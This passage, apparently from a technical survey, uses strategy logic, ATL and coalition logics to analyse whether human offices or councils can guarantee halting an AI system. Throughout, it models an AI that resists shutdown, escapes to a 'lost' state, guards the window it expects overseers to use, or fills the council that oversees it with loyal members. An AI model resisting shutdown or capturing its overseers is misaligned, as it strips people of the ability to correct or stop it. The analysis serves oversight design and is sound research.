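The formula requires a single plan for the offices under which the system runs forever if the AI behaves one way and halts if it behaves another. It is false at *run*, although all three players together can achieve either result. A plan that lets the system run forever never matches the offices' windows while they keep seeing *run*, and they see nothing else until the system is *lost*, so the same plan cannot also halt it. If resistance first led to a visible warning state from which the offices could still halt the system, the formula would be true, because they could wait at *run* and shut down on the warning.

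### The order of the quantifiers

A strategy may depend on any strategy quantified before it, so changing the order of the quantifiers can change whether a formula is true. A second small game shows this, with the two offices now acting as one player, H. The AI chooses which of two servers, L or R, to run on, and at the same moment H chooses which one to cut power to. If they choose the same server, the system halts for good. Otherwise, it is lost for good.

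| H's choice | AI chooses L | AI chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| L | *halt* | *lost* |
| R | *lost* | *halt* |

In this game, ∀z ∃x (AI,z)(H,x) F *halt* is true. If the AI's strategy picks L, some strategy of H picks L too, and likewise for R. But ∃x ∀z (AI,z)(H,x) F *halt* is false, because whichever server H's strategy picks, some AI strategy picks the other one.

The true formula is useful to overseers who know the AI's policy, since they can look up its choice and match it. Overseers who do not know the policy need the other formula, because even though some choice would work against the AI they face, they cannot tell which one.

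Overseers who rely on the ∀∃ formula don't need to know the AI's whole policy. Mogavero and colleagues prove that in formulas with a single goal, what a strategy should do after a given history depends only on what the strategies quantified before it do after that same history. It is therefore enough to predict the AI's next move accurately before H has to act.

With two sides and one goal, ATL can express both orders. The ∀∃ formula is equivalent to ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G ¬*halt*, which means the AI cannot prevent a halt. ATL cannot express the order when a third party comes between the two sides, because an ATL operator has only two places, one for the coalition and one for everybody else. Suppose we remove *wait* from the two-office example. Then ∀x ∃y ∀z (1,x)(2,y)(AI,z) F *halt* is true, because office 2 can match any plan of office 1 that it knows about, even if neither office knows the AI's plan.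 If office 2 has to fix its plan first, the claim is false.

Strategies so far have been deterministic. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2026), in *A Look Back at Strategy Logic*, argue that deterministic strategies miss the essence of simultaneous choice, because the player whose strategy comes second in the formula in effect chooses already knowing the other's choice. For simultaneous games, they propose randomised strategies. If H tosses a fair coin that the AI cannot predict in the two-server game, the system halts with probability one half whatever the AI does.

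If a mismatch only leaves the system running for another round, H still has no deterministic strategy that ensures a halt, because an AI that knows the plan can avoid a match every time. If H instead chooses by coin toss in each round, the chance that the system is still running after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024, and it keeps falling towards zero. In ATL, the result is "no strategy" both for this game and for one in which H is helpless.

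### Naming the AI's policy

Power kept while running, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(*run* ∧ φ), is false in the two-office example because the offices' plan has to work against every possible AI. A developer might reply that the deployed system is one particular AI, and that it complies. Strategy logic can make this reply precise. We leave the AI's strategy as a free variable c and specify separately which policy c stands for:

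∃x ∃y (1,x)(2,y)(AI,c) G(*run* ∧ φ)

If c is "always comply", the formula is true at *run*. Both offices wait, so the system keeps running, and φ holds at *run* as before. φ has its own quantifier over all AI strategies, so it still requires that the offices can shut the system down even if the AI resists. The offices therefore rely on the AI's compliance only to keep the system in use.

An older logic, counterfactual ATL, loses this distinction. *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* (Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, 2007) describes its operator, which means "if this agent committed to this strategy, the following would hold". We evaluate it by deleting all the agent's other actions from the model. Deleting *resist* leaves nine joint choices at *run*, of which two lead to *halt* and seven lead back to *run*.

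Everything inside the operator, including φ, is now evaluated on the assumption that the AI complies. In the pessimistic version of the transition table, a resisting AI turns even a matched shutdown into *lost*, so φ is false, but deleting *resist* makes it true. In counterfactual ATL, people would then count as able to halt the system, even though that power lasts only as long as the AI permits it. The strategy logic formula is correctly false in this case.

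The premise can describe the AI's strategy by a property it ensures, which helps because nobody can write out the policy of a large neural network as a readable rule. Chatterjee and colleagues' 2007 paper has a formula in which player 1 only has to succeed against opponent strategies that ensure some property. For the AI, the property could be G ¬*lost*. An AI strategy ensures this only if it complies for as long as the system runs, since the offices might be waiting in any round in which the AI resists. This premise therefore supports the same conclusion as "always comply", and a verifier could try to prove the premise without listing the AI's individual choices.

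Either premise needs strong evidence, because it covers every history that can arise, including those in which the AI has new tools or has worked out that nobody is testing it. Suppose the AI never resists in 3,000 independent test rounds that are typical of real use. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound on its resistance rate is then about 1 in 1,000 per round. At that rate, it would more likely than not resist at least once in 1,000 rounds. The developer would also have to show that the deployed policy is the one tested, so each retraining would call for new evidence.

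Testing can support the claim that the AI rarely resists, but not that it never resists. To establish the stronger claim, the developer would need a proof about the policy itself or a physical barrier that removes *resist* from the AI's available actions. With a barrier, compliance is a feature of the world model, and plain ATL can express the claim.

### Revocable and irrevocable strategies

In ATL, a nested ability operator lets the coalition abandon its earlier strategy. Ågotnes and colleagues call such strategies revocable and give the example of an agent that can take control of a shared resource only once. In standard ATL, it is true that the agent can ensure it is always able to take the resource next, but only by never taking it. Under their alternative semantics, strategies are irrevocable. Once a coalition adopts a joint strategy, all its other actions are removed from the model,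 so the statement about the agent becomes false.

The revocable reading better captures the power to halt an AI system, because being in control includes being free to change the plan. In the version of the two-office example where waiting is safe, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(*run* ∧ φ) is true in ATL. With irrevocable strategies, the formula is false in every model where a system cannot be both running and halted, because offices that have committed to keeping the system running forever can no longer halt it.

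Sometimes, though, control depends on people sticking to a plan. Suppose every mismatch leaves the system at *run*, whatever the AI does, and office 2 has a standing order to choose A in every round. Office 1 then has a working off switch, since it can choose A whenever it wants a halt. The natural ATL formula for this arrangement is ⟨⟨2⟩⟩G⟨⟨1⟩⟩F *halt*, but it is false at *run*, because the inner operator treats office 2 as free to drop its order and wait. With irrevocable strategies it is true. Strategy logic can express the commitment directly:

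∃y ∀x ∀z (1,x)(2,y)(AI,z) G ∃x′ ∀z′ (1,x′)(AI,z′) F *halt*

The inner part gives office 1 and the AI new strategies but leaves office 2 bound to y. So the modeller can decide for each agent whether it may change strategy.

Whether to treat office 2's strategy as revocable or irrevocable should depend on what holds office 2 to its order. Ågotnes and colleagues compare revocable strategies to intentions and give an engineered controller as an example of an irrevocable one. A relay wired to select window A can be treated as irrevocable. A ministry's policy can change after an election, so a proof that treats it as irrevocable would overstate office 1's power.

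Memory also matters when strategies are irrevocable. "Wait one round, then shut down" prescribes different actions at the same state, *run*, so the offices can commit to it only if their strategy can depend on how many rounds have passed. In standard ATL they don't need this memory, because the nested operator lets them choose a new strategy.

### What rational agents will do

All these formulas treat the other agents either as opponents who may do anything or as followers of a known policy. Rational verification takes a middle course and considers only what agents would do in pursuit of their own goals. Its usual standard is Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent that is missing its goal could achieve it by changing its own strategy alone. With γᵢ for the goal of agent i, strategy logic can express that an equilibrium exists:

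∃x ∃y ∃z (1,x)(2,y)(AI,z) ⋀ᵢ((∃w (i,w) γᵢ) → γᵢ)

In an equilibrium, any agent that could achieve its goal by switching strategies while the others keep theirs is already achieving it. Mogavero and colleagues state that ATL* cannot express this condition for simultaneous games with many players, but Chatterjee and colleagues' 2007 paper translates equilibria into ATL* for two players who take turns.

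Suppose both offices want the system to halt and the AI wants it *lost*. In one equilibrium, both offices always choose A and the system halts. In another, both offices wait forever and the AI resists. Neither office can improve on this outcome alone, so the system is lost even though the two could ensure a halt together.

Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, distinguish whether a property holds in some equilibrium from whether it holds in every equilibrium. In the two-office example, a halt occurs in some equilibria but not all. The two-server game, with the same goals, has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies, because after any result the losing side would have done better to choose the other server. The claims "the system halts in every equilibrium" and "the system is lost in every equilibrium" are therefore both vacuously true. Anyone who offers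 the first claim as a safety guarantee should also show that an equilibrium exists.

Gutierrez and colleagues then allow agents to make binding agreements. They use the core, the set of strategy combinations from which no group could profitably break away together. In the basic version, a group can break away only if its members benefit whatever the remaining agents do. The bad equilibrium in the two-office example is not in the core, because the offices can agree to choose A and so ensure a halt. Every combination in the core ends in a halt, whatever the AI's preferences. This result depends on the offices being able to bind themselves. Gutierrez and colleagues assume that some outside mechanism makes agreements binding, but do not study what it is.

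They also define a version that ignores replies which would leave the remaining agents worse off than before. In the pessimistic table, suppose the AI's goal is never to reach *lost*, and that the offices currently wait while the AI complies. By the worst-case standard, the offices cannot profitably break away, because the AI could answer a matched shutdown by resisting. But resisting would defeat the AI's goal, so under the second standard that reply doesn't count and the shutdown succeeds. If the modeller is wrong and the AI wants *lost*, the same attempt ends in *lost*. ATL's worst-case standard is harder to meet, but applying it requires no assumptions about what the AI wants.

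### Adding long-run averages

People who keep an AI system running usually want something from it. *Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) attaches numbers to states and adds a threshold to ATL*'s ability operator. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ with threshold q is true if coalition C has one joint strategy that both ensures ψ on every outcome and keeps the long-run average of the numbers at q or above.

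In Najib's main example, two warehouse robots must choose the same loading bay to deliver a pallet, and they must keep serving both bays forever. A delivery earns 4 points for the production line that bay supplies, and both lines lose 1 point each time an aisle is blocked. Even if other traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can, the robots can guarantee each line an average of 1/3 by alternating between the bays, and no strategy guarantees both lines more.

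A coalition may be able to meet the temporal goal and the threshold separately but not together. This happens in the two-office example in which waiting is safe, if *run* has the value 1 and the other states have the value 0. The offices can ensure a halt, or they can ensure an average of 1 by waiting for ever. No strategy does both, because a halted system earns 0 in every later round, so its long-run average is 0 however many useful rounds came before the halt. A long-run average therefore suits systems that people intend to run indefinitely, but it undervalues those they intend to use for a while and then retire.

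The thresholds are also fixed numbers, so the logic cannot directly compare what a group earns now with what it would earn by breaking away. Najib suggests that strategy logic's named strategies, combined with payoffs, would allow this comparison.

An oversight specification might require that inspections recur forever and that average output meet a threshold. Suppose a work round earns 1 and an inspection round earns 0. If the offices inspect every k-th round, the average is (k − 1)/k, and they need a counter with about k settings. This fits Najib's general result that the memory a strategy needs can grow in proportion to the threshold's denominator.

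An average of exactly 1 is also possible, but only with unlimited memory. The offices could inspect in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which would satisfy the formula's requirement of infinitely many inspections, but the gap between inspections would grow without limit. A safer specification would set a maximum gap. If it required at least one inspection in every 100 rounds, the best possible average would be 0.99.

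## Who is the coalition when the claim is about humanity, a government or an institution?

In the two-office example, the coalition H was part of the model. For a real institution, someone has to decide which people the coalition includes, and that choice can determine whether the formula is true. Suppose office 1 belongs to one government and office 2 to another. At *run*, "humanity can ensure a halt" is true because the two offices can ensure it together. With the same shutdown procedure, "the first government can ensure a halt" is false because the other office may wait or choose the wrong window.

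Since larger coalitions can do at least as much as smaller ones, "all humans can ensure a halt" is the weakest claim of human control. It follows from the same claim about any government, company or committee. A claim about one government is much stronger, because everyone outside the coalition counts as a possible opponent. The government's strategy has to work even if rival states are helping the AI and the country's own citizens are hiding copies of it. A modeller who finds this too pessimistic can move some outsiders into the coalition or remove some of their actions from the model, but each change is an assumption about how they will behave.

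"The government" is ambiguous. If a cabinet's shutdown order takes effect only when a technician at the data centre carries it out, the formula "the coalition can shut down the AI" is false for a coalition of ministers alone, even if they all agree. It becomes true when the technician is added to the coalition.

### A council of five

Suppose a council of five replaces the two offices. In each round, every member votes to halt or withholds the vote, while the AI complies or resists. If enough members vote to halt, the system halts regardless of what the AI does. Otherwise, it stays at *run* if the AI complies and goes to *lost* if the AI resists.

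Let H now be the five members. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *halt* is true at *run* under both a three-vote rule and a unanimity rule, because all five can vote to halt. So the formula cannot distinguish a council that can still order a halt when two members are absent from one in which any single member can block it.

A stronger requirement does distinguish them:

⟨⟨H∖D⟩⟩F *halt*, for every set D of at most k members of H

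H∖D is the council without the members of D. Those members are outside the coalition, so they may stay at home or coordinate with the AI. Under the three-vote rule, the remaining members succeed if there are at least three of them, so the requirement holds up to k = 2. Under unanimity it holds only for k = 0. With n members and a threshold of q votes, the largest k is n − q. To verify the requirement for k = 2, we need to check only the ten sets of exactly two defectors, because a council that has lost fewer members can do at least as much.

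A low threshold also makes it easier to halt a system that people depend on. The loyal members can prevent a halt by withholding their votes, provided there are at most q − 1 defectors. This limit and the limit for forcing a halt always add up to n − 1, which is four for this council, so lowering the threshold raises the limit for forcing a halt and reduces the limit for preventing one by the same amount.

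| Votes needed to halt | Defectors tolerated when halting | Defectors tolerated when preventing a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |

A limit on the number of defectors is a poor guide if members are likely to fail together. Chin and colleagues argue that civilisation owes much of its resilience to having many parts that fail for unrelated reasons, and that reliance on a few similar AI models erodes that resilience. They cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for enterprise access to large language models by late 2025. If three council members take advice from the same model, one fault in it could produce three defectors at once, which is more than the three-vote rule tolerates. The modeller can instead let D range over the groups that might plausibly fail together, whatever their size.

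Because of the order of its quantifiers, the requirement lets the remaining members use a different strategy for each D, as if they knew who had defected. This makes no difference for the council, because "everyone votes to halt" works against any two defectors. But suppose that three officials can halt a system only if two of them name each other in the same round, and that each may name one colleague or nobody. Whichever official defects, the other two can ensure a halt by naming each other, so the requirement holds for k = 1. Yet no single plan works for all three possible defectors. Each official names at most one colleague, so a plan contains at most one matching pair, and it fails if a member of that pair defects. The stricter requirement, that one plan must work whoever defects, can be expressed in strategy logic with a formula that fixes the officials' strategies before the defector.

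### What each group can force

A winning coalition for an outcome is one that can ensure it. Under the three-vote rule, the winning coalitions for *halt* are those with at least three council members. Under unanimity, they are those with all five, which gives each member a veto.

An effectivity function generalises this to every outcome. For each state and coalition, it lists the sets of outcomes into which the coalition can force the next state. The idea comes from social choice theory, and Doherty, Dunin-Kȩplicz and Szałas illustrate it in *Tractable Model Checking for Fragments of Higher-Order Coalition Logic* with characters from a comic opera. Angelina may marry Edwin, marry the Judge or stay single. She can force the outcome in which she stays single. Edwin alone can only force her not to marry him, which leaves two outcomes open, but together they can force their own marriage.

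For the council, the table gives the smallest sets that each coalition can force at *run*. A dash means that the coalition can guarantee only that one of the three states comes next.

| Coalition | Three-vote rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| one member | – | {*run*, *lost*} |
| three members | {*halt*} or {*run*, *lost*} | {*run*, *lost*} |
| all five members | {*halt*} or {*run*, *lost*} | {*halt*} or {*run*, *lost*} |
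| the AI | {*run*, *halt*} or {*halt*, *lost*} | {*run*, *halt*} or {*halt*, *lost*} |
| one member and the AI | {*run*, *halt*} or {*halt*, *lost*} | {*run*} or {*lost*} |

The last row shows that under a unanimity rule, one disloyal member is enough to give the AI a free choice between staying in operation and escaping control, whereas under the three-vote rule it would need three disloyal members.

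The dash in the first row does not show that a member is marginal. Wang gives a marginalised voter, who can neither pass nor block a bill, as an example of full inability. Under the three-vote rule, every member of the council has full inability over *halt*, but none is marginal, because each can turn a pair into a winning coalition. Voting theorists use the word "dummy" only for a voter who never makes that difference. To identify a dummy, we have to compare coalitions with and without the voter, because the voter's own row in the table is not enough.

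Effectivity functions suit institutions because charters tend to list powers without describing a game. But the listed powers may be incompatible. Suppose a charter lets any two of five members halt the system and any three keep it running. If two members used the first power while the other three used the second, the system would have to be both halted and running. Coalition logic excludes such lists with conditions known as playability, which correspond to the laws of ability, such as the one for combining disjoint coalitions.

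A theorem by Pauly was meant to show that the playable functions are exactly those that come from games, but *Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate Logic* (2017) calls it "not in fact entirely correct". Anyone who starts from a charter would therefore do better to construct a game that produces the listed powers, as the council's voting rules do here.

### Conditions in place of names

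Tolerance of defectors takes one formula per set of defectors, which soon becomes unmanageable. In an assembly of 101 members that decides by majority, there are about 2 × 10²⁹ different groups of exactly 51. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Quantified Coalition Logic*, replace the names in a coalition logic formula with a condition P. In their notation ⟨P⟩ψ means that some coalition that meets the condition can ensure ψ in the next state, and [P]ψ means that every such coalition can. The three-vote council's tolerance of two defectors is then a single formula:

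[subset of H with at least three members] *halt*

The formula needs the words "subset of H" because the AI is a player too. Without them, it would also require that two council members and the AI can ensure a halt, which they cannot. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that their language is no more expressive than ordinary coalition logic, but that its formulas can be exponentially shorter.

The language can also define a veto precisely. A player is a weak veto player for ψ if no coalition without that player can ensure ψ. When no coalition at all can ensure ψ, every player is a weak veto player, so a strong veto player must also belong to some coalition that can ensure ψ. In the pessimistic version of the two-office example, where a resisting AI defeats even a matched shutdown, the AI is a strong veto player for *halt*. Requiring that an AI have no veto over its own shutdown means only that some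 coalition without the AI can ensure the shutdown. If no other machines are players, this is equivalent to the claim that all humans together can ensure it.

Such specifications can easily use the wrong quantifier. Ågotnes and colleagues illustrate their language with majority voting between two outcomes, one of which must result. They express the requirement that one must result as "some coalition can ensure that one of the two outcomes results". Under their definition of the operator, this formula is true if a majority can choose an outcome, so it permits a procedure in which a tied vote produces neither. The formula should require that every coalition can ensure that one of the two outcomes results, including the empty coalition, which can ensure only what happens whatever anyone does.

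*Coalition Alternating-time Temporal Logic*, by Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, adds similar operators to ATL, so that the goals can extend over many steps. One operator means that some coalition of at least n players has the ability. This is equivalent to all players together having the ability, because the largest coalition can do whatever any smaller one can, so the operator does not test for broad support. "Some coalition of at least three players can halt the system" is therefore true even if halting it requires everyone's consent, including the AI's.

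"Some coalition of at most n players" is more informative, especially for bad outcomes. Under unanimity, the AI and one council member are enough to ensure *lost*, while under the three-vote rule four players are needed. Catta, Ferrando and Malvone extended the model checker MCMAS to run such searches. The user limits the coalition's size and specifies which players must or must not be in the same coalition, and the program returns the coalitions that succeed. A regulator with a suitable model could use it to look for the smallest coalition that could defeat a shutdown procedure.

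First-order coalition logic, despite its name, does not quantify over coalitions. Catta, Galimullin and Murano (2025), in *First-Order Coalition Logic*, quantify over the actions that agents take in a single step, and they allow formulas to mention particular actions. For the two offices, this formula is true at *run*:

∃x ∀z ((x, x, z)) *halt*

There is an action x such that, if both offices take it, the system halts in the next state whatever action z the AI takes. As in strategy logic, the shared variable makes both offices do the same thing. If we replace x with a named action A, the formula contains the instruction that the offices have to follow, whereas an ordinary ability formula means only that some suitable instruction exists. The version with named actions is more useful for an institution that has to write an emergency procedure, but the modeller still has to decide whose actions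 to treat as chosen and whose as hostile.

### When the members change

Lists of names go out of date. If three of the five council members retire and others replace them, a formula that names the original members may become false even though the council works as well as before. People usually mean "the current members of the council", whoever they are.

Boella, Gabbay and colleagues, in *Higher-Order Coalition Logic*, let a formula define its coalition as the set of all agents who satisfy some condition, such as holding a role. The condition can refer to relations between agents. In one of their examples, if a coalition can achieve something, so can the group of everyone who collaborates with at least one of its members. Doherty and colleagues extend the language and describe a coalition whose members are controlled by certain agents, either directly or through others. A modeller could use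 such a description for a company and all its subsidiaries, or for the defectors that a hostile company might command.

The language of Boella and colleagues covers only a single step. To reason about longer periods, we need to know what happens if membership changes during a strategy. In ATL a strategy belongs to a particular player, but Jamroga, in *Concepts, Agents, and Coalitions in Alternating Time*, attaches it to the description. At each state the strategy prescribes actions for whoever fits the description at that moment, and everyone else may do anything. Jamroga points out that we already talk this way. When we say that the European Union will implement a policy by a certain year, we do not mean that today's member states will be the ones to do it.

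Reading the coalition as the council's current members is right for ordinary retirements, but it can conceal a takeover. Suppose the AI can influence appointments and gradually fills the council with people who will never vote against it. "The current members can ensure a halt" stays true, because the new members could still vote for one. The formula with the original five names becomes false once three of them have left, so in this case the list of names is better for detecting the takeover.

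Jamroga's language can express the missing safeguard because it can refer to the set of people whom one agent can force into a role. The people whom the AI can bring onto the council should be exactly those who are already on it or would join whatever anyone did. If the AI can bring in anyone else, it can appoint its own overseers. The check does not cover an AI that persuades the people who make appointments, unless the model includes persuasion as an action and specifies when it works.

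### Humanity as a coalition

Chin and colleagues say that humanity differs in kind from a coordinated group. Its goals arise from what billions of people and many institutions do, and it lacks a central authority, stated objectives and a designed control loop. ATL requires none of these for a coalition, which can be any set of players, including the set of all people.

Chin and colleagues also treat humanity as an entity with a collective capacity to set and pursue goals, so the two positions differ less than they appear to. Their example is the ozone layer. People detected that CFC emissions were thinning it, agreed to ban CFCs and enforced the ban, and the layer has gradually recovered. Humanity did this without a central authority, but it needed an agreement and bodies that could enforce it. A model whose only human player is "humanity" leaves out both the agreement and those bodies.

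The all-human coalition is most useful for negative results, as in the test for a system outside anyone's control. If all people together cannot ensure a halt, no smaller group can either, however people are organised. A positive result is much less informative, because it would hold even if a halt required one particular action from each of eight billion people, including those who profit from keeping the system running.

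For a positive claim, it is better to name the bodies that would act and say how many of them could refuse without the action failing. Suppose 20 states host data centres, and an AI system that has copied itself to all of them survives if any one centre stays open. The 20 states can halt it only if none of them refuses. Bringing another 100 states into a treaty would not change this, since each host would still have a veto. The claim that humanity can halt the system is true here, but a diplomat who relied on it would overlook the hosts' vetoes, which are the main problem.

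A claim about everybody can also be weaker than it sounds if it concerns people one at a time. Boella and colleagues give the example of a student, Valerio, who can make any one of his supervisors happy but not necessarily all of them at once. Similarly, an agency with a single response team might be able to protect any one city from an AI-controlled attack but not two at once. The claim "For every person, humanity can ensure that this person is safe" can therefore be true even if somebody has to choose whom to save.

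A claim about humanity also doesn't show which humans are in control. If one person holds the only off switch, "all humans can ensure a halt" is true, because every coalition that includes that person can ensure one. Chin and colleagues note more generally that control is relative, so one group can have it while another has lost it. In Jamroga's example of an access system, an administrator can, at any time, eventually grant or deny anybody permission to enter a building. If the permission were for a bank account or for the AI services on which people's jobs depend, the administrator would have great power over everyone else, even with human control of the AI fully intact.

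The power to direct an AI is more dangerous in this respect than the power to halt it. Suppose three votes on the council are enough to give an obedient AI any order. The council can then direct the AI even if two members defect, but any three members can also turn the AI against the other two. The specification can rule this out by requiring that each member be a veto player for any harm to that member. A council could meet this requirement by keeping the three-vote rule for halting and requiring unanimity for orders that would harm a member.

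The council's voting rules do not protect people outside it. Expressing protection for them requires a different formula, which states that, for every outsider, the council has no strategy to ensure harm to that person. As long as the AI will carry out any unanimous order, this formula is false whatever the voting threshold. The protection has to come from elsewhere, such as a court that can block a harmful order or a design that leaves the AI unable to carry it out.

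## Can the members settle on the same strategy?

In the two-office example, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *halt* is true, and the offices can halt the system in the first round by both choosing window A or both choosing window B. Having two good plans causes no problem in ATL, where a single protagonist chooses for both offices, but offices that decide separately can follow different plans, with one choosing window A and the other window B.

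Suppose the offices cannot talk before they act, have no prior arrangement and see no reason to prefer either window. If each picks A or B with equal probability, two offices match half the time. Otherwise, a resisting AI takes the system to *lost*, and they get no second attempt. If n offices must all choose the same window, the chance of a match is 2¹⁻ⁿ, or 1/16 for five offices. The ability formula is true however many offices there are. It also stays true if two offices choose among a hundred windows, although their chance of matching at random is then 1 in 100.

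A published rule such as "always A" removes the problem if each office expects the other to follow it. But the formula is true even without the rule, so proving the formula doesn't show whether the offices have such a rule.

Some systems would need a secret rule. In the variant where a shutdown works only in the window the AI leaves unguarded, an AI that has read the rule "always A" will guard A every time. If the offices share a secret random schedule, they always choose the same window, and that window is unguarded half the time. If each office picks at random on its own, they succeed only a quarter of the time.

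### Ability without communication

Hawke (2017), in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, argues that coalition logic and ATL in effect assume reliable communication within the coalition. He gives the example of two generals who can defeat an enemy only by attacking together. If they cannot communicate and have not agreed on a time, they may win by luck, but they cannot ensure victory. Generals who can communicate may still fail, for example because the attack works only at the changing of the guard and neither knows when that is, or because one general wrongly believes that her army can win alone and that the other would only get in the way.

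Hawke's logic deals with the lack of communication and assumes that the other obstacles are absent. He calls a game tacit when the members of a coalition cannot communicate, a term he takes from the economist John Harsanyi. The members know the rules of the game, its current state and who is in the coalition. Each treats the coalition's goal as their own, which Hawke calls solidarity. He also assumes minimal rationality, which means that members take an action that guarantees the goal if one is available, and never take one that guarantees failure. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

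He adds a second ability operator, ((C)), for coalitions in tacit games. Like coalition logic's operator, it concerns only the next state. Suppose the two members of C are the only players. To evaluate ((C))φ, we first delete every action that makes φ fail whatever the other member does. The formula is true if at least one member then has an action that guarantees φ whichever of the remaining actions the other member takes.

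The two offices fit this definition if we assume that the AI always resists and so has no choice to make. For the goal *halt*, we delete *wait*, because a halt is impossible if either office waits. Each office can still choose A or B, and neither choice guarantees a match, so ((1,2)) *halt* is false. If we abolish window B, deleting *wait* leaves only A, and ((1,2)) *halt* becomes true.

No formula of coalition logic can distinguish the version with one window from the version with two. Hawke proves this for a pair of games with exactly this structure. In both versions, either office alone can prevent a halt, and the two together can decide whether one occurs. The second window doesn't change what any coalition can force, but it means that a shutdown succeeds only by luck if the offices don't coordinate.

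In coalition logic, a group that can ensure a goal can also ensure anything the goal implies. This does not hold for ((C)). Let *haltA* be true only if the system has halted in window A. Both B and *wait* then guarantee failure, which leaves only A, so ((1,2)) *haltA* is true. But *haltA* implies *halt*, and ((1,2)) *halt* is false. Two offices ordered to "halt the system in window A" can do so without talking, but they cannot be sure of succeeding if the order is just "halt the system", so an emergency order should be narrower than its purpose requires.

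The law that disjoint coalitions can combine their abilities fails too. Suppose stopping a system requires cutting both its power and its network connection, and each office can do either job but only one per round. Office 1 can ensure that the power goes off, and office 2 can ensure that the network goes down. Without communication, they cannot ensure both, because nobody has assigned the jobs and both offices may cut the power. Hawke's counterexample has this structure.

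The law about larger coalitions still holds in Hawke's two-player logic. If one member can guarantee the goal alone, that member will do so, and the other cannot prevent it.

### Three or more players

A model of AI control nearly always has at least three players, because the AI is one of them, and Hawke shows that his definition does not extend straightforwardly to such games. In his example, two members of a coalition each choose 0 or 1 while an outsider also chooses. If both members choose 1, they succeed whatever the outsider does. Any other pair of choices succeeds only if the outsider makes the right choice. Sensible members would both choose 1. But choosing 0 can still succeed if the outsider helps, so the original test does not delete it, and the members count as unable.

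Hawke tentatively proposes deleting more actions. Members would ignore any action that is not part of some joint action with which the coalition can guarantee the goal. In his example, this removes action 0 and gives the right answer.

The repair works for the council of five under unanimity but fails under the three-vote rule. Under unanimity, a member who withholds the vote guarantees that no halt follows, so we delete withholding, all five vote to halt, and the council has the ability. Under the three-vote rule, the other four can carry the motion when one member withholds, so withholding belongs to some winning joint actions and we cannot delete it. No single vote guarantees a halt either, so the council counts as unable. This is absurd, because five people who all want a halt would vote for one, and the three-vote rule makes it easier for them to succeed than unanimity does.

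The definition gives members no reason to vote when their own votes may not be needed. The game-theoretic idea of dominance provides one. An action is dominated if some other action succeeds whenever it does and also succeeds in at least one further case. On the council, voting to halt succeeds whenever withholding does, and it also succeeds when exactly two colleagues vote to halt. Hawke sketches a stronger operator that assumes members never take dominated actions. On that assumption, the council can halt the system under either rule.

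He also sketches an operator for coalitions in which only some members can talk to each other. Suppose three offices must all choose the same one of two windows. If none of them can talk, they match by chance a quarter of the time. If offices 1 and 2 can talk, but not to office 3, the chance rises to half. With m groups that cannot reach one another, it is 2¹⁻ᵐ, however many offices each group contains. Connecting two groups therefore doubles the chance of a match, while adding a line inside a group that can already talk does not change it.

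### Discarding inferior strategies

*A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability* (Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, 2007) already based its account on dominance. Each member starts with all available strategies and discards any that is worse than another, given that member's beliefs about the world and about which strategies the others have kept. These discards may make more of the other members' strategies inferior, so the process repeats until no one has any left to discard. The team is jointly able to achieve its goal only if every combination of the remaining strategies succeeds.

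Ghaderi and colleagues let their agents move in turn, but the same elimination works for the two offices if neither sees the other's choice. Each office discards *wait* but keeps both A and B, because A is better if the other chooses A and B is better if the other chooses B. If one then chooses A and the other B, they fail, so the offices are not jointly able to halt the system. The AI is easy to include, since agents outside the coalition keep all their strategies.

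Two of the 2007 paper's examples show again that an easier goal can be harder to achieve. They concern agents P and Q and a fact that P knows. Here P is an inspector who knows whether an AI system is safe and either signs a log or does not. Q is an operator who does not know whether the system is safe but knows that the inspector does. The operator sees the log, then shuts the system down or leaves it on.

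Suppose the goal is that the inspector signs if and only if the system is safe, and that the operator shuts it down if and only if it is unsafe. They can achieve this without prior arrangement, because the inspector knows what to do and the operator can treat a missing signature as a warning.

If the requirement about the signature is dropped, only the operator's decision has to be right. Ghaderi and colleagues prove that the pair can no longer achieve this new goal, even though every course of events that achieved the old goal also achieves the new one. The inspector might sign the log when the system is safe, or might sign it as a warning when the system is unsafe. Either code would work if the operator read it the same way. But both survive the elimination, so without the signing requirement to fix the meaning of a signature, the operator cannot tell what it means.

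Weakening the goal further can restore the ability. Suppose an unsafe system does no harm while the log is unsigned, so leaving it on then also counts as success. The inspector now has a good reason never to sign for an unsafe system, and the operator can leave the system on whether or not the log is signed. The pair thus loses the ability and then regains it as the goal gets weaker. A verifier who has proved joint ability for a strict specification would therefore have to prove it again for a relaxed one.

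Dividing the work can replace communication. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance show this in *On Joint Ability in the Presence of Sensing* with a safe that has two locks. Two agents alternate, with two turns each, and must press the right button on the first lock and then on the second. Pressing a wrong button sets off an alarm, and so does pressing the first lock again once it has been released. An agent can use a turn to read a lock's combination. If one agent can read and operate only the first lock and the other only the second, they can always open the safe, even if neither sees what the other does.

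If both agents can operate both locks and neither sees the other's actions, they are no longer guaranteed to have joint ability. Suppose the second agent knows both combinations and decides to open the safe alone. The first agent, unaware of this, reads the first combination and then presses a lock that the second agent has already released, which sets off the alarm. The second agent's extra knowledge creates a second good plan that clashes with the first. Two agencies with overlapping powers over the same AI system could fail in the same way, even if each is competent to act alone.

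### People who coordinate without talking

These logics may understate people's ability to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people often solve coordination problems by choosing an option that stands out, now called a focal point. Two officials who had to choose between windows A and B would probably both think of A, because it comes first. Hawke deliberately sets this reply aside and assumes that his agents cannot solve the problem by describing their options differently.

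A focal point makes a match more likely, but the members cannot be sure of one unless they have also agreed on a rule. If each office independently chooses A with probability 0.9, two offices match 82 per cent of the time, but five match only 59 per cent of the time.

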